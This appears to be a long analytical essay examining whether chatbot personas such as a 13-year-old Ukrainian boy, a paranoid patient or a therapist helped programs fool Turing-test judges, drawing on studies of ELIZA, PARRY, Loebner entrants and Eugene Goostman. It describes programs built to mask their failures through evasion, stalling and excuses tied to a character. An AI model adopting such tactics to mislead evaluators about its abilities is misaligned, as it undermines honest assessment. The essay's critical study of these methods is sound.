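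The students may still have heard her mistakes, even though the response was missing. In a preliminary test, Hanulíková and colleagues had other students press a button at every grammatical error. These students caught 93 per cent of the errors in the Turkish woman's speech and 97 per cent in the Dutch woman's.

A Turing test judge is more like the students pressing the button, because the judge is looking for faults. The judge will probably notice most of a foreign persona's errors, so the persona has to give the judge a reason to excuse them. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed in ordinary chat, or when a judge has relaxed after deciding that the witness is human.

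The errors also have to suit the persona. In *Not all errors are the same*, Caffarra and Martin (2019) played Spanish listeners Spanish sentences in a native and an English accent. English speakers often get the gender of Spanish nouns wrong but seldom confuse singular and plural. Number errors produced a P600 in both accents, but gender errors did so only in the native accent. A program posing as a Ukrainian would presumably do better to drop "the" and "a", which have no equivalent in Ukrainian, than to make mistakes at random. Such expectations may form early, since *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers* finds that children's reactions differ too.

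### What a foreign speaker loses

A foreign accent can lead people to excuse a speaker's grammar but also to doubt the speaker's facts. Fairchild and Papafragou recount a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar that used true but little-known statements, such as "Ants don't sleep". People thought the statements less likely to be true when the speaker had a thick foreign accent. Gibson and colleagues cite other research which found that listeners also consider people with foreign accents less educated and less intelligent, and are less inclined to hire them.

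Believing that a speaker is foreign can even make people hear faults that aren't there. In an experiment by Rubin that Lev-Ari describes, everyone listened to a recording of a native speaker of American English. Those who saw a photograph of an Asian woman heard more of an accent than those who saw one of a white woman.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that listeners may both forgive and doubt foreigners because they expect them to make mistakes. An expected mistake hardly surprises listeners, but a person who is expected to make mistakes may also seem less intelligent or reliable. Shifting standards theory would predict roughly this pattern. Listeners judge the foreigner favorably when asked whether a sentence was acceptable from someone like that, but unfavorably when asked whether a statement is true, because the standard for truth is the same for everyone.

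Which of these matters more in a conversational test depends on what the judge has to decide. Someone scoring competence may trust a foreign persona's correct answers less. A Turing test judge has little reason to care whether a trivia claim is true, and a witness who seems a bit dim can still seem human. The credibility penalty may also be weaker in typed chat, since Lev-Ari and Keysar found it in listeners who heard a thick accent. In Fairchild and Papafragou's study, which used written sentences, Yuqi's true statements scored no lower than Emma's, although participants were rating how much sense the statements made, and most of the statements were common knowledge.

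None of these experiments shows whether people would still make allowances for a speaker who might be a machine, as a chatbot's persona requires. The participants assumed that they were reading or hearing a person, so they risked nothing by forgiving the speaker. A Turing test judge could also explain any odd sentence by supposing that a machine wrote it.

### Age and illness

Many personas rely on youth or illness instead of a foreign language. Hanulíková and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Berkum and colleagues in which people's brains responded differently when a statement didn't fit the age, sex or social class conveyed by the speaker's voice. The response came while people were just starting to work out what the sentence meant. This shows that people quickly form expectations about what a child would say. It doesn't show that they excuse a child's mistakes, and these expectations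 could count against a program that plays a child if it used a phrase no child would.

An experiment on illness comes closer to showing that listeners make allowances for a speaker. When someone hesitates before naming an object, listeners usually infer that the object is hard to name. Arnold and colleagues, whose work Lev-Ari summarises, told some listeners that the speaker had object agnosia, a disorder that makes objects difficult to recognise. These listeners no longer drew the inference, because the disorder gave them another explanation for the hesitation. A judge who believes that a witness is ill might likewise attribute a strange pause or a wrong word to the illness, and so learn less from it about whether the witness is a machine.

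### A chatbot modelled on a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a description can change how people rate a chatbot. In two experiments, with 140 and 120 participants, each person planned a trip by text chat with what they believed was an AI system, choosing a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, a setup known as a Wizard-of-Oz study.

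The workers searched a database of flights and hotels, kept their tone neutral and often used prepared replies. If a participant asked about something that wasn't in the database, the workers said they didn't have the information. They didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant.

In the first experiment, some participants read no description of the bot, and the others read that it was modelled on one of four characters. Khadpe and colleagues had chosen these characters using ratings from other people. The "trained professional travel assistant" came across as competent and warm, and the "shrewd travel executive" as competent but cold. The "toddler" seemed warm but not competent, and the "inexperienced teenager" seemed neither warm nor competent.

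Before the chat, participants rated how easy, frustrating, useful and warm they expected the system to be. Afterwards they answered the same questions about their experience. They also said whether they would keep using the system, and whether they would cooperate with it or help it. All answers were on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
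| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Participants expected much less of the less competent characters than of the competent ones but rated them higher afterward, although the same five people typed for all of them. Participants who read no description expected a usability of 2.99, close to what others expected of the competent characters. People seem to assume that a chatbot will be fairly good unless told otherwise.

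These were live chats, so the words were less strictly fixed than in the experiments with written sentences. An automatic comparison of vocabulary found no reliable differences between the groups, but conversations with supposedly warm characters were longer, averaging 101 words against 82 for the cold ones. The workers couldn't favour the toddler on purpose, but a participant who was more patient with it might have drawn better answers from the workers.

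Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 participants from the first experiment because the participants suspected that a human was typing. In most of these cases, the worker writing the replies had made a typing error or taken too long to respond. The participants had no reason to look for a human, but they still took an error or a delay as a sign of one.

A third experiment found that hardly anyone would choose the toddler in advance. Eighty new people read one of the four descriptions and said how likely they were to try the system. The professional averaged 3.35, the executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. (The paper's statistical tests for this experiment imply more than 80 participants, so its exact significance levels may be wrong, but the gap between the professional and the toddler is large.)

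Timing explains some of the apparent inconsistency. Before using the bot, people can judge whether it can book a flight only from its description, so it makes sense to prefer the bot described as a professional. After a successful booking, they know what it can do and no longer need the description as evidence, but the description still affects how impressive the booking seems.

### Contrast and assimilation

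Psychologists call this second effect contrast, in which people judge an experience by how far it beats or misses what they expected. The opposite effect is assimilation, in which people see more or less what they expected, so a flattering description improves their opinion. After the chat, people should favour the system described as a toddler if contrast is at work, and the one described as a professional if assimilation is.

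Khadpe and colleagues found contrast for competence, while their results for warmth leaned towards assimilation. People were more willing to cooperate with characters described as warm (4.23) than with those described as cold (3.85), and they talked to the warm ones for longer. But their ratings of the characters' warmth were similar, at 3.64 and 3.50.

One possible reason is that the chats revealed a lot about the bot's competence and little about its warmth. Users could see whether the bot found a suitable flight back to Montreal and compare the result with what the description promised. Neutral messages about hotel prices could come from a warm character or a cold one, so the description could influence impressions of warmth more. If so, assimilation is likely when the evidence is vague, and contrast is likely when the performance is obvious and far from what people expected. Khadpe and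 colleagues cite earlier research that also found assimilation, in which people rated an interactive system higher after seeing a positive review of it. But none of the three experiments varied how clear the evidence was, so this explanation remains a guess.

The second experiment suggests that the contrast effect needs a wide gap. It compared five warm characters, with about 20 people for each. People's intention to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. A "middle schooler", about the same age as the Eugene Goostman persona, had no reliable advantage over the more competent characters. People were also much less willing to cooperate with the middle schooler (3.52) than with the toddler (4.50). With so few people per character, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit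 from the middle schooler persona, but the toddler's large advantage may not carry over to a 13-year-old.

Contrast also differs from an allowance because it gives extra credit for a success rather than discounting a failure. Khadpe and colleagues' bot mostly succeeded, because a trained human was running it, and competent flight booking is a pleasant surprise from a bot described as a toddler. The researchers do conclude that users tolerate gaps in knowledge better when they expect little. They describe one participant who tested the childlike bot with many questions, got apologies instead of answers to some of them, and still wanted to use it again. But the database had the same gaps for every character, and the researchers never compared a capable bot with a bad one. A weak program in a Turing test makes far more mistakes, so much of its success would have to come from allowances.

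The third experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who expect little of a system will also forgive it more. It combined people's answers about how likely they were to tolerate the system's errors with their willingness to cooperate. The combined score was 2.80 for the competent characters and 1.58 for the others, so people who had only read the description expected to be less patient and helpful with the toddler or the teenager. They may not have wanted to deal with a travel agent of that kind, or they may have misjudged how they would behave once they were chatting.

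All participants included in the analysis of these experiments believed the chatbot was a machine and took "toddler" as a description of software. The results are therefore more relevant to product ratings than to the Turing test, where the judge has to believe they are talking to an actual child.

A description can also affect more than ratings of quality. In *Great Chain of Agents*, Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) gave 341 online workers a chatbot that helped them with their tasks and presented itself as one of several human or non-human characters. When it appeared as a book, the workers found the tasks less mentally demanding but felt less motivated to do them. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which people were more aggressive towards robots that appeared to be Black or Asian, and other work in which people found female voice assistants friendlier but less intelligent.

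Few customers would try a chatbot that a company describes as a toddler. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract people with a competent character and then lower expectations once the chat begins, for instance by having the bot say that it is still learning. A program in a Turing test doesn't have to attract anyone, because the organisers assign it a judge, who must talk to it even if a 13-year-old character doesn't appeal to them.

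## What did the early character programs show?

The makers of early chatbots often chose characters whose normal behaviour resembled their programs' failures. ELIZA (1966), which had no knowledge of the world, played a therapist. PARRY (early 1970s), which often missed the point of questions, played a paranoid patient. Later programs played a whimsical talker and a clone with failing memories. Several of these programs fooled people, but it is hard to tell how much the characters contributed.

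### ELIZA the therapist

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to study how people and computers could converse in ordinary language. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he never meant it to be a chatbot, and people came to see it as one after the program spread without his involvement.

Weizenbaum (1966) explains ELIZA's method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". The foreigner can still seem interested by asking "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA's rules work in the same way. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces, the third of which is "hate". A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), puts that piece into a stock question, and ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the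 same with any other verb, including one the user had made up.

Each template belongs to a keyword, and some keywords outrank others. Once the program has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it works on a single phrase. If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or reuses something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had found no keyword and reused an earlier phrase, but the reply looks like a therapist's insight.

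Weizenbaum chose the therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one side is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stresses that this assumption comes from the patient and may be wrong. It also meant that he didn't have to store any facts about boats.

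ELIZA's role as a psychiatrist may do more than lead people to excuse its errors, because they may not see any errors in its replies. The role also affects what people type. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA worked best when he first told people to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, and people rarely ask a psychiatrist to do arithmetic or name a capital city.

People could also mistake ELIZA for a human without thinking of it as a therapist. Rapp (1990), in *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, retells a story about a company vice-president who found ELIZA running on a terminal and thought he was typing to the system administrator. When he asked for a product demonstration, the program asked why he wanted one. After a few more questions like this he swore at it, and on Monday he told off the bewildered administrator. Another contributor to the same online discussion replied that this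 was "not quite what happened", but close. If the story is roughly true, the vice-president thought his colleague was being difficult and never suspected a machine.

### PARRY the paranoid patient

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY as a model of paranoia. He theorized that paranoid people look for hostility in what others say and try to protect themselves from humiliation. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program searches each message for word patterns and classifies the message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. PARRY counts "How is your sex life?" as an insult and "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a threat.

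Malevolent messages raise three variables in PARRY, called fear, anger and mistrust, while benevolent and neutral messages lower them. The program then selects a prewritten reply that suits the topic and their levels. For example, if anger is high and the other two are moderate, it may select a hostile reply such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

When PARRY recognises nothing in a message, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the current topic or starts a new one. Most people who did this would seem not to be listening, but a patient in a psychiatric hospital might seem suspicious or evasive, as a psychiatrist would expect of someone with paranoia.

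The program could still give answers that had nothing to do with the question. In a conversation that Rapp quotes, someone asks PARRY how it would pay rent and buy food when it left the hospital. It answers "It's about eight o'clock", perhaps because the question contained the word "when". The person asks what that has to do with the question, and PARRY says that being there isn't helping.

### How psychiatrists explained its answers

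In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) had eight psychiatrists each interview a paranoid patient and the program PARRY by teletype, a typewriter that sends and receives messages. The researchers told the psychiatrists that they would be interviewing hospital patients and that the teletype was used to remove cues such as tone of voice. They did not mention that one patient might be a program, but some of the psychiatrists suspected that the computer was doing more than passing messages.

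The set-up helped PARRY in other ways. One researcher corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached the program. The computer also typed every reply at the same steady speed, so the psychiatrists could not use pauses or typing rhythm to tell the program from a person.

After each reply, the psychiatrist rated how paranoid it was on a scale from 0 to 9 and explained the rating aloud. The explanations show psychiatrists making allowances for odd replies. One psychiatrist asked PARRY why it had brought up the underworld, and it replied by asking what information he had on the underworld. He called this "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and said it was common in paranoia. When it later answered a question with "No one has any power over gangsters", he recognised a non sequitur, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. After another answer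 that made no sense, he blamed his own question, which he said hadn't worked very well.

These judgments were reasonable. A psychiatrist who interviewed one of the real patients also complained that an answer went off on a tangent and called it guarded. Paranoid people do give such answers, and the psychiatrists had no particular reason to think they were talking to anything else.

Sometimes a failure didn't fit the character. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage, because its irrelevant replies made it seem inattentive and unable to understand. Colby and colleagues treated this as a fault to correct, since they were trying to model paranoia. If the program had only needed to pass as human, brain damage would have excused its failures just as well as paranoia.

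Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the interviews, again without being told that a program was involved. Among all 41 raters, 20 thought the patient more paranoid, 15 thought PARRY more paranoid, and 6 gave them the same final rating. The researchers took this as evidence of a good simulation, but the total combines two versions of the program. Of the 17 psychiatrists who saw a strong version, which had delusions about the Mafia, 11 rated it more paranoid than the patient and 2 rated it less paranoid. Of the 24 who saw a weak version without delusions, 4 rated it more paranoid and 18 less. The researchers had intended the versions to differ, but much of the apparent closeness to real patients came from averaging a version that seemed too paranoid with one that didn't seem paranoid enough.

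### Which one is the machine?

Colby and Hilf then sent 100 psychiatrists a pair of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, told them that one of the two was a computer model, and asked them which it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. In case psychiatrists didn't know enough about computers, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of a computer scientists' association. Of the 67 who replied, 32 chose correctly.

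Both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. But the people who knew about the program could only read the transcripts. Colby and Hilf deliberately didn't tell the interviewers about it, because people who know that a program is involved tend to ask questions designed to expose it. They admit that PARRY would have failed if expert judges had done the interviewing.

Colby later ran a test of that kind, which Rapp summarises from a 1981 article. Ten psychiatrists interviewed a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes each, and decided after every exchange whether they were talking to a person or the program. Five correctly identified PARRY. This is much better evidence than the transcripts, but with only ten judges, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 20 per cent or as high as 80.

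The judges in PARRY's tests knew that the human would be a paranoid patient, so they had good reason to expect strange answers from the human. They wouldn't have had that reason if a witness had merely claimed to be paranoid. The results therefore show that PARRY was hard to distinguish from paranoid patients. The range of patients was also narrow, because the 1971 interviews involved only four, one of whom took part four times.

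### Answers at random

The most revealing experiment, reported by Colby and Hilf (1973) in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, used RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random from the same stock, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the machine.

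| Judges and program | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatrists reading transcripts, PARRY | 21 | 20 | 51% |
| Computer scientists reading transcripts, PARRY | 32 | 35 | 48% |
| Psychiatrists reading transcripts, RANDOM-PARRY | 34 | 35 | 49% |
| Psychiatrists doing the interviews, later PARRY | 5 | 5 | 50% |

So a program that paid no attention to the conversation did as well as one that did. The psychiatrists had noticed that something was wrong with it, because the researchers also asked them to rate the transcripts on scales from 0 to 9. A separate group of psychiatrists had rated the ordinary PARRY and its patients on the same scales:

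| Average rating | Patients paired with PARRY | PARRY | Patients paired with RANDOM-PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to understand language | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

RANDOM-PARRY seemed far more disordered and bizarre than the real patients, but this didn't help psychiatrists pick it out, most likely because they took its strangeness for a symptom.

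Another possibility is that psychiatrists in 1973 had little idea how a program would talk. If they expected a computer to be orderly and logical, random answers might have seemed human. The computer scientists should have had a better idea, but they saw only the ordinary PARRY.

In the ratings, PARRY was reliably less disordered and less bizarre than the random version, but its advantage in understanding language was small enough to be due to chance. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which one is the machine is too crude a test for improving a program, and that ratings on separate scales are more useful because they show what needs fixing.

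### Weizenbaum's joke and Colby's defence

In a 1974 letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, Weizenbaum made fun of PARRY by suggesting that, by the reasoning behind it, a machine that never responded would be a successful model of a patient who never responded.

The joke shows that any test of resemblance can be easy to pass if the character is undemanding enough. If both transcripts contain only the doctor's questions, nobody can tell which one came from the machine. Rating them on separate scales wouldn't help either, because the silent machine and the silent patient would get the same scores on all of them.

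The same year, Colby answered PARRY's critics in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974), without naming Weizenbaum. He accepted that asking which respondent is the machine is a weak test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". He wrote that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

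Colby took more seriously the objection that PARRY's prewritten replies were paranoid enough to create the same impression without any theory of humiliation behind them. He replied that a program still needs rules for choosing among its replies, and pointed to the random version's high ratings for thought disorder. That is a fair defense of PARRY as a model of paranoia, but a poor defense of its ability to pass as a person, because the random version had passed just as easily.

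Colby's best reply to Weizenbaum's silent machine is probably that PARRY, unlike that machine, contains a theory that could turn out to be wrong. If paranoid people are defending themselves against humiliation, treatment that makes them less sensitive to humiliation should also make them less paranoid. Colby also thought that students could practise interviewing on PARRY before they met real patients. But Weizenbaum was right that the judges were too lenient, whatever the theory's merits.

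### Whimsical conversation

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the Loebner Prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised its first contest in 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, whose members included Weizenbaum, as Stuart Shieber recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The programs of the time couldn't have handled open conversation, so the organisers let each one stick to a single topic. Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation". Shieber regarded this as a clever way around the rules, because whimsy is a style of talking and not a subject. If a program's topic is wine, a judge can test its knowledge of wine. Whimsy is much harder to test, because an irrelevant answer may be just what a whimsical person would say.

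Weintraub's program therefore gave judges much the same reason to excuse its answers as PARRY did, but without simulating an illness. It also had an advantage over most personas, because whimsy was its topic in the contest and it didn't have to persuade judges that it was whimsical first.

Shieber also objected to the prize itself. He thought programs were too far from passing a real Turing test for a contest to encourage serious research, and that the prize would reward tricks instead. The 1991 result supports his view, though it doesn't show that every later winner relied on a trick.

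### The Wilcoxes' characters

Bruce and Sue Wilcox entered a different character in each of three successive Loebner contests and came first twice and second once. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) explains how they built the characters. Sue writes a character's biography, which ran to 25 pages for a character called Angela, and turns it into things the character might say. Bruce converts these into rules that look for combinations of words and print a prepared reply, much as ELIZA's did but on a far larger scale. Their first character, Suzette, had about 16,000 rules.

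The programs are designed to control the conversation. They ask a question, with replies prepared for the most likely answers, then usually give the character's own view before moving on. When no rule fits, the program "quibbles", or stalls with a vague reply. If someone asks whether it has free will, it may say "I did, but someone stole it yesterday." Quibbles make up 18 per cent of Angela's rules.

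Of these programs, Suzette had the most elaborate excuse for bad answers. The Wilcoxes first made her a technician on Mars, then an art student in Hawaii, and finally a clone with false memories of being that student. They admit this was confusing, but say it "accounted for her inability to answer everything", because the memories were breaking down. They don't say whether any judge heard this story. A judge who didn't know about the failing memories couldn't have excused a bad answer because of them, though the story may have helped the Wilcoxes write a consistent character.

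In 2010, a judge asked the character Suzette who she would vote for, and the program tried to change the subject. The judge kept repeating the question, which is a good way to expose a program that has no answer. But the Wilcoxes had written replies for people who repeat themselves. Suzette complained about the repetition, sounded increasingly angry, then gave up and acted bored. According to the Wilcoxes, these reactions convinced the judge that Suzette was human.

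Suzette's anger, unlike a paranoid patient's evasions, didn't require the judge to believe anything unusual about her, since almost anyone would get annoyed at being asked the same question over and over. The program also had to detect the repetition and respond to it in a sensible order, so the judge's verdict was at least partly an effect of the program's output. The Wilcoxes had written the emotional replies for another reason, after reading logs in which men sent Suzette sexual and abusive messages.

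The Wilcoxes thought Angela was much better than Suzette, and they attributed the improvement mainly to its follow-up replies, not its character. Angela had more than 1,500 specific answers to "why?", whereas Suzette could mostly only stall. Angela could also discuss about 100 topics at length, while Suzette covered 320 shallowly. Each new character came with a new program, so the contest results can't show which character worked best.

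### The missing comparison

None of these tests compared the same program with and without its character. Weizenbaum could have shown readers ELIZA's replies, telling some that the speaker was a therapist and others that it was a dinner guest. Colby could have told half of his judges that the human in each pair was an ordinary hospital visitor. If those judges had found PARRY much easier to spot than the other half did, that would have been evidence that the paranoid character was hiding its mistakes.

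RANDOM-PARRY comes closest to such an experiment, but it removes the program's ability to respond to what people say instead of changing the character. The result suggests that this ability made little difference to whether psychiatrists could tell the program from a paranoid patient. Nobody tested RANDOM-PARRY's replies on judges who expected a healthy person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the psychiatrists' unfamiliarity with computers.

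The strong and weak versions of PARRY differed in character, since one was more paranoid than the other. But Colby and colleagues used them to test how paranoid each version seemed to judges who didn't know that a machine was involved.

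## Did Eugene Goostman pass because he claimed to be 13 and Ukrainian?

The persona probably helped Eugene Goostman, but the records can't show how much. Its makers expected people to excuse a 13-year-old's ignorance, and some of its replies make sense only from a child or a foreigner. Yet in six of the ten conversations that counted towards its pass in 2014, it never gave its age or nationality. A rival program that openly played a robot also did almost as well.

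### A boy from Odesa

Russian-born Vladimir Veselov and Ukrainian-born Eugene Demchenko created the program in 2001. Veselov told the broadcaster RFE/RL that they wanted a general text-processing tool that could, for instance, calculate the price of an insurance policy. The Loebner Prize was an easy way to show it off.

Demchenko invented Eugene. In The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014), Veselov recalls that Demchenko wrote a story about the boy and they made him funny because Demchenko came from Odesa, "a city with lots of funny people". Eugene has a guinea pig, a gynaecologist father and a friend called Vova. The program mostly picks from prepared answers, but can also look things up in an encyclopaedia and do very simple sums. When it has no answer, it asks a question.

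Veselov has explained Eugene's age in several ways. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), he says Eugene can claim to know anything, but his age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The Aperiodical's *Turing centenary Turing Test results* quotes an earlier explanation, that 13 is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

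He was more guarded after critics accused the team of gaming the test. When RFE/RL asked whether people expect less skilful answers from a teenager, he said this "may have been part of the reasoning", but added that anyone can admit to not knowing something. He told The Calvert Journal that adults don't know everything either, and that many people make mistakes in English, which is a second language for him and many of the developers.

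All of this is true, but a child can plead ignorance more often than an adult, and about easier things, without seeming odd. The remark about English suggests that some of the program's mistakes were unintentional. People writing jokes in a second language will make errors whatever character they choose, and making the character Ukrainian explained those errors.

The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* goes further and claims that the makers admitted choosing a foreign child to exploit the test. But in the remark it quotes as their admission, they only call Turing's test a joke. Veselov's comments about the boy's age are better evidence of what they intended.

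### From 25 to 33 per cent

Shah's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) lists the program's results in three contests: 25 per cent at Reading in 2008, 29.17 per cent at Bletchley Park in 2012, and one third at the Royal Society in 2014.

The 2012 contest had 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. According to *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (2012), Goostman won the prize partly because its personality was realistic and stayed consistent between replies. The organisers ran two-party and three-party tests side by side, and Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, report that the three-party version was harder for the machines. The 29 per cent that newspapers reported can't be a share of the 30 judges, since eight judges would make 27 per cent and nine would make 30. Seven tests out of 24 would give 29.17 per cent.

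On 6 and 7 June 2014, 30 judges held 150 three-party tests with 30 hidden humans and five programs. Each judge met every program once, for five minutes, alongside a different human each time. Goostman therefore had 30 tests, and the judge failed to identify it as a machine in ten of them.

Warwick and Shah (2016) report in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the organisers had warned the judges to expect children and non-native English speakers. The judges therefore began the test knowing that a human witness might share Goostman's claimed youth or his lack of native English. They saw the same hint on the score sheet, where anyone who chose "human" was asked whether the person was a child, a teenager or an adult, and whether they were a native speaker. Teenagers and non-native speakers did take part, so some allowance for odd English was reasonable.

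The program's score of ten out of 30 comes from a small sample. Treating the judges as a random sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 51 per cent for its true pass rate (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Counting only the six judges who called it human gives an interval of about 10 to 37 per cent. If one more judge had spotted the machine, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent, and the university's rule required more than that. With so few tests, the steady improvement that Warwick and Shah see since 2008 could easily be luck.

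The score sheet also removed much of the protection that a three-party test normally gives, because it let judges give each witness a separate verdict instead of choosing between the two. Four of the six judges who called Goostman human also called the real person human, although they knew that one of the two was a machine.

Only three of the 30 judges rated Goostman above the person. All three called the person a machine, while two called Goostman human and one was unsure about it. Another seven gave both witnesses the same verdict. If those seven had tossed a coin to choose between the two, Goostman would have beaten the human in about 22 per cent of its tests. Because judges could give both witnesses the same verdict, a judge who was generous to everyone could raise Goostman's score, as in a two-party test.

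### The ten conversations

Warwick and Shah printed the ten successful conversations in 2015, with the judges' verdicts.

| Judge | Verdict on Goostman | Age or nationality given in the chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Human, non-native speaker | From Odesa, in the last reply |
| 3 | Human | A boy of 13 |
| 10 | Human, female teenager, non-native speaker | Hinted at being a "little" boy |
| 20 | Human, adult man, native speaker | None |
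| 29 | Human, adult man, non-native speaker | None |
| 30 | Human, male teenager, non-native speaker | None |
| 8 | Unsure | None |
| 12 | Unsure | From Odesa |
| 19 | Unsure | None |
| 21 | Unsure | None |

Judges 20 and 29 can't have been excusing a child, because they thought they were talking to an adult. Judge 29 guessed that the witness was "quite a mature person", and the program replied that this was possibly right. The program gave its age only to Judge 3, an expert on robotics.

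Language seems to have mattered more than age. Four of the six judges who called Goostman human took it for a non-native speaker, but only Judge 2 had read that it came from Ukraine. The other three presumably got that impression from lines like "Where do you came from, by the way?"

Judges drew the same conclusion about programs that had not claimed to have learned English as a second language. Judge 29 also took a program called JFred for a non-native speaker, and another judge thought the same of one called Ultra Hal. People apparently can attribute strange English to a foreign speaker without a persona that suggests it, although the organisers' warning may have helped.

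Judge 2 learned about Odesa only after four minutes, and it is unclear whether that was soon enough to excuse the earlier replies. Warwick and Shah write in their 2015 paper that judges could reread the transcripts, but in *The importance of a human viewpoint* they write that the screen cut off and judges had to rely on first impressions.

#### What the replies rely on

The ten transcripts contain 58 replies from the program. Three mention being young, and three mention coming from Ukraine or never having been to London. Seventeen include a question about the judge's job or home, and every conversation has at least one such reply.

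A few of the program's replies rely on its claimed youth. When Judge 10 asked what was happening, it asked whether it was a hobby to put tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys", which is close to asking for leniency. In a 2012 transcript that David Auerbach analysed in Slate, it answered a question about work by saying it was too young to make money. When a commenter on Aaronson's blog asked how to add two fractions, it replied, "I am only 13, so I'm attending school so far". Most 13-year-olds have learned to add fractions, but a judge who didn't think of that might accept the reply.

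Other replies rely on weak English, such as "What are you usually doing when it's rain?" and "Could you rephrase your question? I've been bewildered a bit!" The second is especially useful because it gives the judge more work and reveals nothing about the program. In the experiments on non-native speakers, readers also forgave the speakers' clumsy wording, but not their false statements.

Eugene's foreign persona could excuse an irrelevant answer as well as bad grammar. Judge 21 mentioned having a view over London, then asked what the witness could see from the bedroom window. The program replied that it had never been to London and, after some fumbling, mentioned Big Ben. The program had reacted to the word "London" and missed the question, but it sounded like a foreigner keen to show off.

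Most of the program's evasions didn't need the excuse of being 13 or Ukrainian, because an adult native speaker with an irritating sense of humour could have written them. When Judge 2 asked about breakfast, the program replied that it wouldn't answer "such a provocative question". It told Judge 20 that its plans were secret. When Judge 19 typed "greeting!", it told the judge to calm down, and when the judge mentioned working in a curry stall, it asked the judge not to shout. It was probably reacting to the exclamation marks in both messages.

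Auerbach thinks Goostman's jokes and questions were meant to make judges forget that they hadn't received an answer. In the 2012 transcript, the judge asked twice about the Queen's Jubilee and then gave up. Auerbach suggests this may have been because the witness seemed young or foreign. But he also describes MGonz, a foul-mouthed program that kept a student arguing for 90 minutes in 1989 without claiming to be a child or a foreigner. MGonz had an easier task than Goostman, because the student had no warning that MGonz might be a machine.

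The answer about a three-legged camel is mainly a joke. When Aaronson asked how many legs a millipede has, the program answered two, but added that "Chernobyl mutants" might have up to five, which suits its Ukrainian persona. It then gave exactly the same answer about an ant's legs as it had about a camel's, a repetition that neither youth nor weak English explains.

In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), Warwick and Shah object to this kind of evidence because people who visit a chatbot online already know they are talking to a machine. Aaronson may also have used an older version. Still, a judge who asked Aaronson's questions would have seen the same weaknesses. Veselov told RFE/RL that most judges asked things like "how are you?" and "where are you from?", with only a few trick questions, such as what colour a red car is.

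The persona also gave judges new ways to catch the program. Another commenter on Aaronson's blog wrote to it in Ukrainian, and it didn't understand. In June 2014, when Judge 12 pointed out that Ukraine was in the news, the program replied that it had stopped following the news because of the competition. RFE/RL noted that it still had Leonid Kuchma as Ukraine's president, although he had left office in 2005. Veselov said the team hadn't updated its knowledge for the contest because new material could interfere with old replies.

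### The organisers' explanation

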